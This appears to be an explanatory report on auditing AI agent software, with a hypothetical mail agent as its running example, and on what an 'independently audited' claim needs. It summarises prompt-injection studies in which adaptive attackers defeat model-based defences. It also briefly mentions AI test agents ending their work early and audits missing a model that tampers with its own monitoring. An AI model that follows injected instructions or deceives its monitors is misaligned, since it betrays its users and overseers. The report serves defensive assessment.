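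When the attacking agents ran on any of three Gemini Flash models, they failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts in each. Attempts within a scenario build on each other, so the scenario is the sensible unit to count, and the rule of three puts the success rate below about 3%. When the attackers ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 with the full budget of 320. The 3% limit therefore held only for attackers running on the weaker models.

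These success rates may not carry over to a real product. The planted instructions were for harmless actions, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task, and models may be less likely to follow obviously harmful ones. The researchers also switched off Google's defences outside the model. A smaller test kept those defences on and used the older Gemini 3.6 Flash. In it, a version of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

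*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine defence set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was a filter, written in ordinary code, that checks each reply before it reaches the user. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put the leak rate below 0.02%, but that rule assumes independent attempts, and the attempts of an attacker who learns are not independent. A better reason for confidence is that the filter checks every reply, whatever the model writes. For the mail agent, such a filter could look for a known password, but recognising everything private in an owner's mail would be much harder.

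### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed test uses a list of attacks that someone wrote before seeing the defence. An adaptive attacker watches how the defended system responds and changes the attack until it works, as a determined criminal would.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tests the mail agent's own defence, which puts markers around text from outside, and another that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. As few as 1% of the attacks in a standard fixed set succeeded, but an adaptive search beat both defences more than 95% of the time. Human attackers also succeeded 265 times against the markers and 178 times against the repeated request. According to the mail agent's threat model, some hostile instructions will get past its markers, but with a patient attacker, nearly all of them could.

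Other defences have done little better. Zhou and colleagues describe one study that defeated all eight defences it tested, with success rates above 50%, and another that defeated all twelve, mostly with rates above 90%. The original evaluations of most of those twelve had reported rates near zero. Of the 20 defences of model behaviour in their review, five had a full adaptive test, seven had a partial one and eight had none. They conclude that defences relying on a model's judgement "have a shelf life".

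The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares existing defences on two small models, using the most successful attack on each defence. On one model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. On the other, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. The defences that looked strongest in the fixed test failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive attacks, so a maintainer who chose a defence by its fixed-test score could have chosen a weak one.

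Some papers report defences that hold. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that attack success rates stayed low when its developers tested their own defence with an automated method that uses feedback to improve its attacks. This is better evidence than a fixed test, but it covers only one attack method, chosen by the people who built the defence.

A search can also fail because it was poor. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence, reports that an adaptive attack tool made no progress against most of the combinations of model and defence it was tried on. The paper states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against fixed attacks. On Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, a search that fails equally often against weak and strong defences scores zero.

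A test of model behaviour can go out of date when attackers switch to a different model, even if neither the software nor the model it uses has changed. In Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73 of 100 attacks when the attackers also used Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 34 of 100 when they used Gemini 4 Argon.

### Re-testing after a change of model

Replacing the model can affect the mail agent's resistance to attack much more than any change to its code. When the strongest attackers had 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87 of 100 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 34, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, in 1. If the maintainers switched to a cheaper model, an auditor's earlier results on hostile messages would no longer apply.

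The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) ask auditors to confirm that independent audits take place at least once a year and cover material changes. Audit policies should name the changes that trigger a new audit, such as model updates, retraining and shifts in how people use the model. Providers should recheck their security controls after an update and re-test repaired models, under attack where applicable. The guidelines are for companies that build models, but a project that uses someone else's model has similar reasons to re-test. The mail agent's maintainers would need to cover at least the following:

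| What to test again | Why the old result may not hold |
|---|---|
| All recorded hostile messages, many times each | The new model may follow instructions that the old one ignored. |
| A new adaptive search | Attackers adapted the recorded messages to the old model. |
| Past findings that the maintainers fixed by rewording the prompt or adding markers | The auditors confirmed those fixes with the old model only. |
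| How often the model asks to run a command | If it asks more often, tired owners may approve commands without reading them. |
| Whether every command still passes through the approval window | The new model may phrase its commands differently, and the maintainers may have changed the code that reads them. |

The last check can be short because the window is ordinary code. The adaptive search is the expensive part, and a small project might reasonably pay an outsider for that search and little else.

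### What audits do achieve

*The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026) reports that at least 68 of 135 attacks on blockchain finance projects in the first half of 2026 hit projects with an earlier public audit. Those 68 attacks accounted for $721 million of the $940 million in losses. These figures can make audits look useless because they leave out the audited projects that nobody attacked successfully.

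*SoK* (2022), an older survey of the same industry, includes unaudited projects. Attackers had hit 23 of 563 audited projects (about 4%) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (about 15%). Although 41% of the victims had been audited, an audited project was only about a quarter as likely to be a victim. The difference may partly be because careful teams are more likely to pay for audits. But audited projects may also hold more money and attract more attackers, in which case the true benefit of an audit would be larger.

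Auditors are also good at finding design flaws, which tools tend to overlook. *LISA Technical Report* (2025) compares an AI audit tool with the best human auditor on one smart-contract project. The tool found several medium-severity flaws but none of the three high-severity ones, while the human found all three and missed several medium-severity ones. The report suggests that some of the serious flaws may depend on what the developers intended, which is often not written in the code. Newer tools may do better, but they still need a way to learn what the program should do. The lost permissions found in the OpenClaw audit are flaws of this kind.

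An audit also pressures maintainers to make repairs and has someone else check them. The auditor found that the mail agent's first fix for the file-name flaw did not work. Outsiders can also see from a published report which commit the auditors examined and which parts they left out. Bybit's customers could in principle have learned from such a report that nobody had reviewed the approval interface. Beyer calls audits "narrowly effective but broadly incomplete", and this seems fair for AI software too.

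### One large audit or many smaller checks

A project with a fixed budget can spend it on one large audit or spread it over several smaller ones. A large audit gives the auditors time to understand the design, which they need to notice flaws such as a helper agent running with the wrong person's permissions. However, it covers only one commit, and the auditors share habits and blind spots.

Repeated short audits by different firms address both problems. Reviewers differ so much that a second team will probably find more than the first team would in the same extra time. But each new team spends its first days learning how the program works, which may take up most of a one-week audit. A good threat model shortens this learning period.

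Bug bounties and audit contests bring in many more people. *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (2025) describes a platform whose contests last three to seven days. Its 352 contests from April 2021 to October 2024 yielded 1,361 high-risk flaws, and the paper notes that the bugs found there are typically hard for machines to detect. Large contests are expensive, though. *SPECA* (2026) describes a four-week contest on 11 programs that run the Ethereum blockchain, with a prize pool of $2 million. Of the 366 submissions, 101 were valid, which works out at about $20,000 per valid issue if the organisers paid out the whole pool. They also had to reject the other 265. A volunteer project would have neither the money nor the time for this, and cURL ended its bounty because of low-quality AI reports. A bounty also produces no list of what people examined. If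 no reports arrive about the mail agent's attachment code, the code may be sound or nobody may have looked.

AI-assisted review is fast enough to run on every release. Lv and colleagues' tool took about 40 minutes per agent on average and confirmed 44 flaws across five agents. But it missed 5 of the 20 known OpenClaw flaws, and nightly runs would probably miss many of the same ones, because the runs are far from independent. AI reviewers may also stop too soon. In the penetration-testing study, most of the AI agents ended their tests early, one in under 20 minutes, while the professionals kept finding flaws.

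The best use of a modest grant for the mail agent is probably one audit of a few weeks, focused on the approval window and the attachment code, after the design has settled. The maintainers should set aside enough money for a different firm to spend a few days on the next change that affects either of them, such as the "always allow" button, or on the next change of model. Automated and AI-assisted review can run on every release in between, and a bounty can wait until somebody has time to read the reports.

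## When a project may say it was independently audited

Now that the audit is over, the mail agent's maintainers want to put "independently audited" at the top of the project's home page. Most visitors will never open the auditors' report, so those two words will be all they learn about the project's audit status, meaning what the project tells the public about who audited it and when.

The claim is true if the maintainers can name an outside party that had no stake in a favourable result, state which version and parts it examined, and point to a report or summary that the party endorses. They also need to give a date and the status of the fixes. A project that lacks any of these may have done useful security work, but it should not call that work an independent audit.

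A firm, here called Example Security, spent two weeks in March 2026 auditing the approval window, the attachment code and the agent's response to hostile mail. It audited a commit from shortly before the release of version 2.0. In April the auditors confirmed that the maintainers had fixed every finding, and version 2.0 included the fixes. Version 2.1, with its "always allow" button, followed in June.

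### Where each condition fails

A project must name its auditor so that readers have someone to ask. "Audited by a leading security firm" doesn't meet this requirement, even if it is true. The auditor must also come from outside the project. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, notes that some companies describe their internal audit departments as independent. These departments have some freedom from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues don't think that is enough for credible assurance.

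An auditor has a stake in the result if its pay depends on what it finds. If the contract had held back half of Example Security's fee until the report contained no high-severity findings, the maintainers could not call the audit independent, however careful the auditors were. Brundage and colleagues also want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, and audit firms to avoid depending heavily on one client. Other fields typically limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A flat fee still leaves some pressure, because the auditor may hope for more work from the client. Ruling this out would disqualify most paid auditors, so it seems fair for a project to call its audit independent if nothing the auditor receives depends on the result and the project discloses who paid.

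Leaving out the scope makes a narrow result look broad. Example Security never examined the code that writes the mail agent's logs, so "the mail agent has been audited" would mislead an owner who worries about private mail ending up in those logs. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from one part. If a company has a well-controlled public product and an internal tool with much broader permissions, a good audit of the product is little evidence about the tool. The scope should also include the settings the auditors tested.

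The maintainers would break the condition about the report if they wrote in a blog post that "Example Security found no serious problems", because the auditors rated the file-name flaw high. Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to give the scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions with the auditor's reservations, and the reasoning. The report should explain each exclusion, including any that resulted from a refusal of access. The public can receive a redacted or summarised version. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, since a signature requirement has improved results in financial auditing.

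After the maintainers' first repair, a file called `$(reboot)` could still restart the computer, so "all findings fixed" would have been false. They could have published the audit then, as long as they listed the finding as open.

Readers can't tell from an undated claim whether it is out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to be stated with the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when any of them changes. By that rule, the mail agent's claim about the approval window lapsed in June with version 2.1, three months after the audit. The claim about hostile mail lapses whenever the hosting company replaces its model.

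### From self-review to unsolicited review

A project can't call a review by its own maintainers an independent audit, however thorough it is. Maintainers know the code best and can start immediately, but they bring the same assumptions to the review that they brought to the code, and outsiders can't tell what they skipped.

A volunteer might be a security engineer who uses the mail agent and reads its code over a few weekends. Being unpaid removes one kind of pressure, but the volunteer may be a friend of the maintainers or may have written some of the code. Volunteers are also seldom required to write a report. If this one has no part in the project and publishes a report that states its scope and the version reviewed, the maintainers can fairly describe it as an independent review by that person.

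A paid firm offers more time, an established method and a reputation to protect. Its weakness is that the client chooses the firm and has a large say in the scope. Brundage and colleagues report that letting companies pick their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they want research on other ways to pay auditors.

Sometimes a model vendor pays for the audit, as with the OpenAI programme under which Trail of Bits reviewed OpenClaw. The maintainers then do not control the auditor's fee, but the vendor has its own interests. If it also hosted the mail agent's model, it would probably prefer the auditor to find fault with the agent's code rather than the model. The maintainers should therefore name the funder next to the auditor.

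Researchers who examine a project uninvited have no obligations to its maintainers, but some work for companies that use the findings to advertise their products. They also tend to publish the flaws they found without listing everything they examined. A project can link to such work and say which flaws it fixed, but it should not call the work an audit unless the researchers state its scope.

### Grading independence on three axes

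Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, want auditors to report separate independence grades, each from 0 to 3, for three things: the principal (whoever controls the auditor), the substrate (the components whose failures a system inherits, such as its model, tools and hosting) and the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What an AI auditor shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
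|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators | Model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent itself, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team under the same management | Tools, guardrails or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or the model's provider, because they keep the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only by inventing a record before signing it |
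| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No machine-learned component, and a separate path to the data | Only someone who has broken the sealed hardware that produces the records |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because corrupting any one of the things graded is enough to get an undeserved good verdict. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the audited system's own model on that system's account of events, the overall grade is 0.

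The substrate grade is the newest idea here, and it matters when an AI system does the reviewing. Suppose the mail agent's model misses a share $p$ of hostile instructions, and an AI reviewer misses the same share. If their misses have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both miss an instruction is:

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p$ = 0.1 and no correlation, both miss 1% of the instructions. With a correlation of 0.44, they both miss about 5%. Ghanem and Al-Bander get 0.44 from an earlier study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. The formula for the effective number of judges is:

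$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Setting $n$ to 9 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ to 2 gives $\rho \approx 0.44$. Even an unlimited panel with that correlation would be worth only about 2.3 independent judges. The judges in the study scored text rather than auditing software, so Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the figure as indicative.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what their model implies for audits of a purchasing agent. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family, on tamper-evident records, catches and reports 8.9% of the faults that the agent missed, in the category where it does worst. An in-house team with different models, a rule-based checker and stronger records reaches 51.6%. These figures follow from values they chose, such as an in-house team reporting 60% of what it finds and an outside firm 90%. A different assumption about the top substrate grade lowers the 51.6%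 to 30.6%. The calculation also leaves out anything human auditors find by themselves, so it is not evidence that in-house teams do better than outside firms. It is a good reason to ask any auditor who relies on AI which model it used. If nobody discloses the model, Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the substrate grade at 1.

Example Security would get a 2 for control, because it is a separate organisation working for the maintainers. Important checks that a person repeats by hand get a 3 for substrate, because the person shares no components with the agent. If the conclusions about hostile mail rest on the hosting company's logs, the audit gets a 1 for evidence and a 1 overall. Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to publish all three grades, and "2, 3, 1" is more useful to a reader than "1". In their model, audits with an overall grade of 1 catch anywhere from nothing to 51.6% in their worst category.

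A high evidence grade doesn't guarantee a complete record. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification provider that monitored 3,413 public addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read them only in part. For 74 of these, it had read exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the instrument's limit. The provider could have signed each of these records correctly even though it covered only the beginning of a file. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what the auditor excluded and why.

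### Assurance levels for frontier companies

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits by how much the auditors take on trust. Their levels apply to companies that develop frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art.

| Level | Duration | Access the auditors need | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
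| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its programming interface, with the option to switch safety filters off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view inside key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems in systems they did not sample; secret training runs |
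| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere; short-notice inspections; hardware samples to test; several separate audit teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 costs $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately, and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. Auditors at this level take the company's statements largely at face value, and some other professions would not call this an audit. A frontier company that says only "audited" therefore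 leaves out the most important fact, which is the level of the audit.

The mail agent's maintainers don't train a model, so they can't claim an AAL. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined the model. The mail agent's claim should therefore state that the hosted model was outside the scope. The maintainers could also copy the form of a sample conclusion for AAL-1, which gives the length of the evaluation and the kind of access, then reports finding "no evidence" of a particular ability, without calling the system safe.

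### Does a scan by an AI system count?

Some tools have "audit" in their names but do something much narrower than an independent audit. `npm audit`, a command in the JavaScript package manager npm, compares a project's dependencies with a list of known vulnerabilities. It doesn't look for new flaws in the project's own code.

The scanner Agent Audit reads the project's code. A maintainer can install it and run it with one command, and Zhang and colleagues report that it scanned about 22,000 lines in under a second. It follows data within a function but not from one function to another, so it would probably miss the mail agent's file-name flaw, where the name passes from the agent's code into a library. It also doesn't send the agent any hostile messages. If the scan finds nothing, the project can say that Agent Audit reported no problems, but not that the project passed an audit.

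AgentLens maps an agent's parts and then attacks them, which is much closer to what a human auditor does. Twelve of the issues it found have public identifiers in CVE, the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities. But Lv and colleagues assume that a maintainer or an in-house security engineer will typically run the tool, and when they do, it is a self-review. An outside firm could use the same tool in an independent audit.

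*Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026) is an interview with Peter Stöckli, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab, and shows how an outside team can work with AI. The lab's agents begin with a threat model that lists a program's components, entry points and user actions, and usually what each is meant to do. The intended purpose matters because a library may be designed to run commands. Running commands is a vulnerability only if the library does so unintentionally, and attackers can exploit it only if untrusted data reaches that code.

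The agents then work on narrow tasks to find flaws. The lab started with login and permission checks, since models are good at finding inconsistencies, such as a check that is missing in one place but present in similar ones. A researcher validates every report before the lab sends it. Each report contains a working demonstration of the flaw and usually comes from the researcher's own account, so maintainers know whom to ask. The researchers also help write and test the fix. Stöckli says maintainers fix 95% of the flaws the lab reports, and he believes this practice is part of the reason.

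The 95% is the lab's own figure, but it suggests that the reports are accurate and useful. It doesn't measure how many flaws the lab misses. A researcher who checks each report removes false alarms but won't notice a flaw the agents never reported. An outside team that works this way also needs to state which parts of the program the agents covered, and preferably have a person read the riskiest code. If the lab sent the mail agent's maintainers three reports, the maintainers could say so and describe the fixes, but the project would still not have been audited.

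A scan by an AI system is therefore not an independent audit, even if an outsider runs it. An outside team can use AI in an independent audit if it checks the results and meets the other conditions. Ghanem and Al-Bander let AI systems produce hypotheses and evidence, but they require a signature from a named person who has the authority to withhold the opinion.

### What open-source schemes ask for

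The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) awards open-source projects badges at passing, silver and gold levels. OpenSSF's *Criteria Discussion* explains that projects certify themselves because paying outsiders to evaluate millions of them would not scale. OpenSSF's software fills in or overrides some answers, and users can check the others. OpenSSF thinks the risk of false claims is small but gives no figures.

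OpenSSF's *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (All Levels)* requires an assurance case for silver. The case must include a threat model, the trust boundaries, and arguments that the project applied secure design principles and countered common weaknesses. For gold, the project must have performed a security review within the last five years that considered its security requirements and boundary. The project's own members may do the review, and they may use tools, but a person must also look for problems that tools can't detect, particularly in the design.

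OpenSSF's badge website has a gold badge itself. *BadgeApp*, the site's public entry, states that the maintainers assessed the project's security themselves, that this "was not an independent evaluation", and that the criterion doesn't require one. Other projects could copy that wording.

Five years is a long time for AI software. A project could hold a gold badge in late 2026 based on a review from late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out.

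The passing level requires neither a security review nor an assurance case. The toolkit in OpenSSF's *agentic-security-harness* entry tests AI agents and has a passing badge. The project wrote some of the answers in the entry itself, while others, such as a note that all its web addresses are encrypted, look automatically generated. The badge is not evidence that an outsider reviewed the code, though a visitor who sees a security badge on a security tool might assume so.

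OpenSSF also publishes the Open Source Project Security (OSPS) Baseline, a separate set of controls with three levels. At level 2, a project that has made a release must assess the most likely and most damaging security problems in its software. At level 3, it must also carry out threat modelling and an analysis of its attack surface, the parts of the software that an attacker can reach. Neither control requires an outsider or has an expiry date.

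CNCF is stricter with projects seeking graduated status, its highest maturity level. *Graduation Process* (varodrig) lists the security items for Kubeflow, a set of tools for running machine learning on Kubernetes. They include a third-party security review, with a plan for resolving its moderate and low findings, while a silver or gold OpenSSF badge is only suggested. A graduated project should therefore have an outside review to cite, though users still need to know which version it covered and when.

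### How many claimed defences outsiders can check

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) project scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents on how exposed they are, how much damage they could do and how well they defend themselves. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports that 83% of the defences claimed for these agents lacked independent verification. Defences that limit the damage, such as running the agent's commands in isolation, were the hardest to verify.

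The 83% figure counts defences, not agents, so it doesn't mean that 83% of the agents had no audit. Eugene Neelou, who leads the project, also defines independent verification as evidence from public sources rather than a vendor's confidential documents. If a firm had audited a defence but the vendor kept the report private, the defence would presumably count as unverified. A detailed public document by the vendor might count as verification even if no outsider had tested the defence. The figure is therefore better evidence of how little buyers can check than of how few audits take place.

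Help Net Security describes AIRQ as the work of independent researchers but doesn't name their employers or funders. Readers therefore can't tell from the article whether any of the researchers works for a company that sells agent security, and so has an interest in alarming results.

AIRQ also found that scores for different builds of one platform could differ more than scores for entire classes of agent. An audit of the version a vendor ships may therefore be a poor guide to the version a customer has configured.

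### Statements for the mail agent

The table applies the conditions to statements the maintainers might make. The second-to-last row assumes that an outsider once reported a single bug to them, and the statement in the last row dates from before the audit.

| Statement | Verdict | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| "Independently audited." | Overstated: no auditor, scope, version or date | "Example Security audited the approval window, the attachment code and the response to hostile mail in March 2026, before the release of 2.0. It did not examine the logging code or the hosted model. A grant paid for the audit. The full report is here." |
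| "Example Security confirmed that we fixed every finding it reported, and 2.0 contains the fixes." | True | None needed |
| "Example Security audited the approval window", on the download page for 2.1 | Overstated: the window has changed | "Example Security audited the approval window before the release of 2.0. No outsider has reviewed the 'always allow' button, which we added in 2.1." |
| "The audit proved that strangers can't run commands on your computer." | Overstated: auditors can miss flaws | "The auditors found a way for a stranger to run commands without approval, and we fixed it. There may be others." |
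| "Independent tests show that the agent resists prompt injection." | Overstated: the result covers one set of attacks and one model | "In March 2026 the auditors sent 300 hostile messages and none succeeded. The hosting company may have changed its model since." |
| "Version 2.1 passed a security audit", after the maintainers ran Agent Audit | Overstated: this was a scan by the project itself | "We scanned 2.1 with Agent Audit, which reported no problems." |
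| "OpenSSF has verified our security", next to a silver badge | Overstated: the project certified itself | "We have a silver OpenSSF badge, based on our own answers." |
| "Security researchers have audited our code." | Overstated: one bug report is not an audit | "An outside researcher reported a flaw in version 1.8, and we fixed it in 1.9." |
| "We maintain a threat model. No independent party has audited the mail agent." | True | None needed |

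Many projects have a threat model and no audit, as in the last row. A slightly fuller version of that row's wording would be: "We wrote our threat model ourselves and last revised it for version 2.0. No independent party has audited the code." If a project leaves this out for fear of putting users off, some readers will assume that an audit exists. "Audit planned" is acceptable only if the project has an agreement with an auditor and can give a date. If an outside firm wrote or reviewed the threat model, as 7ASecurity did for Super Tanks, the project can say so, but should add that the firm did not test the software.

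## Certificates, audit laws and false claims

Suppose a small company starts selling the mail agent to law firms as a hosted service. The firms' purchasing departments ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, not for Example Security's audit. Having one of these documents can decide whether a supplier wins a contract, according to an Inc. newsletter on the compliance industry. Outside examiners issue both, so the sales staff will be tempted to call the product "independently audited", even though the examiners looked mainly at how the company runs itself.

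### What the certificates cover

| Document | What the examiner assesses | Who issues it | What it leaves open about the mail agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | A company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | A licensed accounting firm | Whether a command can get around the approval window |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The way an organisation manages its information-security risks | A certification body, usually under the supervision of a national accreditation body | Whether the code that opens attachments is sound |
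| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The way an organisation manages the AI it develops or uses | A certification body | How often the model obeys hostile mail |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent's security, safety and reliability, along with the company's policies on matters such as privacy and accountability | An auditor that the standard's owner has approved | Flaws that the tests did not trigger |

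For a SOC 2 report, the company describes its system and asserts that its controls meet criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Outside accountants then test that assertion. In a Type 1 report, they judge the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, they also judge whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For example, the mail-agent company might require a second engineer to approve every code change, and the accountants would check a sample of changes for those approvals.

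Suppose two engineers approved the "always allow" button, which lets a stranger's command run without the owner's consent. The accountants would have nothing to report, because the approval control worked and nobody asked them whether the change was safe.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate, though companies often blur the two. LiteLLM, whose package attackers backdoored in March 2026, announces in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that it is working with Vanta, which sells compliance software, to "recertify" for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. An opinion on a company's controls does not establish whether a particular download is clean, so a customer needs evidence about the download itself.

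The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes its standards but leaves certification to separate bodies, which read an organisation's documents and then visit to check whether staff follow them. An ISO 27001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The organisation sets the scope and gives reasons for leaving out any control listed in the standard. The listed controls include secure coding and security testing, so an auditor may well ask for the coding rules and some test records, but does not search the code for flaws. ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. A company could meet it and still sell an agent that sometimes follows instructions in malicious emails, provided it had assessed that risk and recorded its decision.

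AIUC-1 comes closest to examining the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents, wrote the standard. Testers attack the agent, for example with prompt injection, and repeat the tests at least quarterly during the certificate's one-year life. The law firms would learn much more about hostile mail from these tests than from a SOC 2 report. However, testing a running agent from outside would reveal the file-name flaw only if a tester thought to send a file with such a name. The startup also earns money from the standard's success, although an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to keep the tests strict.

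Any of these companies may also have paid for a code audit. A customer who wants to know should ask for that report by name.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants classify conclusions by how much work the auditor did to reach them. Reasonable assurance means that the auditor gathered enough evidence to state a conclusion outright, for example that the controls worked in all important respects during the year, though some chance of error remains. Limited assurance takes less work, mostly questioning staff and checking that the records make sense, and the auditor concludes only that nothing came up to suggest the claim is wrong. A SOC 2 report gives reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for their lowest level of audit uses "no evidence" wording, which is closer to limited assurance.

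Suppose one in ten of the hosted agent's code changes skipped the second engineer's approval. An auditor who checks 40 changes at random has about a 98.5% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). An auditor who interviews the lead engineer and checks two changes has a 19% chance, unless the engineer admits the problem. Both auditors could honestly report that they found nothing wrong.

### Who may act as an AI auditor in California

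Two California bills on AI audits became law on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors must tell the agency which standards they apply and what supports any claim they make about the accuracy of their methods. The agency publishes this information, along with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

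Under AB 1405, a registered auditor may not have an interest in the client, other than a reasonable fee, that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not audit anything it designed, built or operated for the client, or assign a person who, within the past 12 months, worked for the client and had a significant part in the matter under audit. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor could accept an offer as soon as the audit ends.

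The auditor must sign and date the report, which must give the audit's scope, results and limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. This covers much of what a reader needs to judge an audit claim, but the auditor has to give the report only to the client, and AB 1405 does not require the client to publish it. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards if their reports address the required subjects.

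The other law, SB 813, creates an official designation for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish its criteria for these "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The organizations may charge market rates, but their pay may not depend on an audit's result, and they may not rely on the assessed company for their operations or management. Each must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence. These reports need not include the results of individual audits.

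The office of Senator McNerney, the author of SB 813, describes the framework as voluntary. Under the enacted text, no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence and may help the developer, but it does not settle the case.

Neither law requires the mail agent's volunteers to commission an audit. Example Security's work on the approval window would probably not be a covered audit, because it tested a promise the project had made rather than compliance with a state law. Most SOC 2 reports would probably be excluded for the same reason. But if a California statute required a law firm to have certain controls in the agent, anyone who audited those controls would have to register. That seems to include an unpaid volunteer working on someone else's behalf,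 since AB 1405 forbids unregistered auditors from conducting audits as well as selling them.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Cooley gives its effective date as 1 January 2028, while another law firm, Morrison Foerster, gives 1 January 2027 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The dates differ because the duties in the statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, start at different times. From 1 January 2027, large developers need a current disclosure statement on file with the state to develop or operate a frontier model there. The duty to commission audits starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company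 first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

A model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audit duty applies only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The mail agent's volunteers fall outside the duty because of these thresholds, not because of the software's licence. A large company that trained a model of this size would need audits even if it gave the model away, because the Act counts making a model available for others to use or modify as deploying it.

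The audit covers the section of the Act on managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A flaw that leaked one law firm's mail would fall far below that threshold. The section requires a large developer to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased models from theft. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so an auditor who kept to the text could leave it out, although Cooley describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act.

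Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie any payment to the result. The auditor must have unredacted access to everything reasonably necessary, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises. The report must name the people involved, describe their methods and conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

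Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact material for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The copy it sends the state is also redacted.

The Act's test is whether the developer has "substantially complied", but it does not specify whether the auditor must provide reasonable or limited assurance. It relies on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" to determine how much work is enough, and there is little established practice for auditing AI. Two auditors could therefore reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work.

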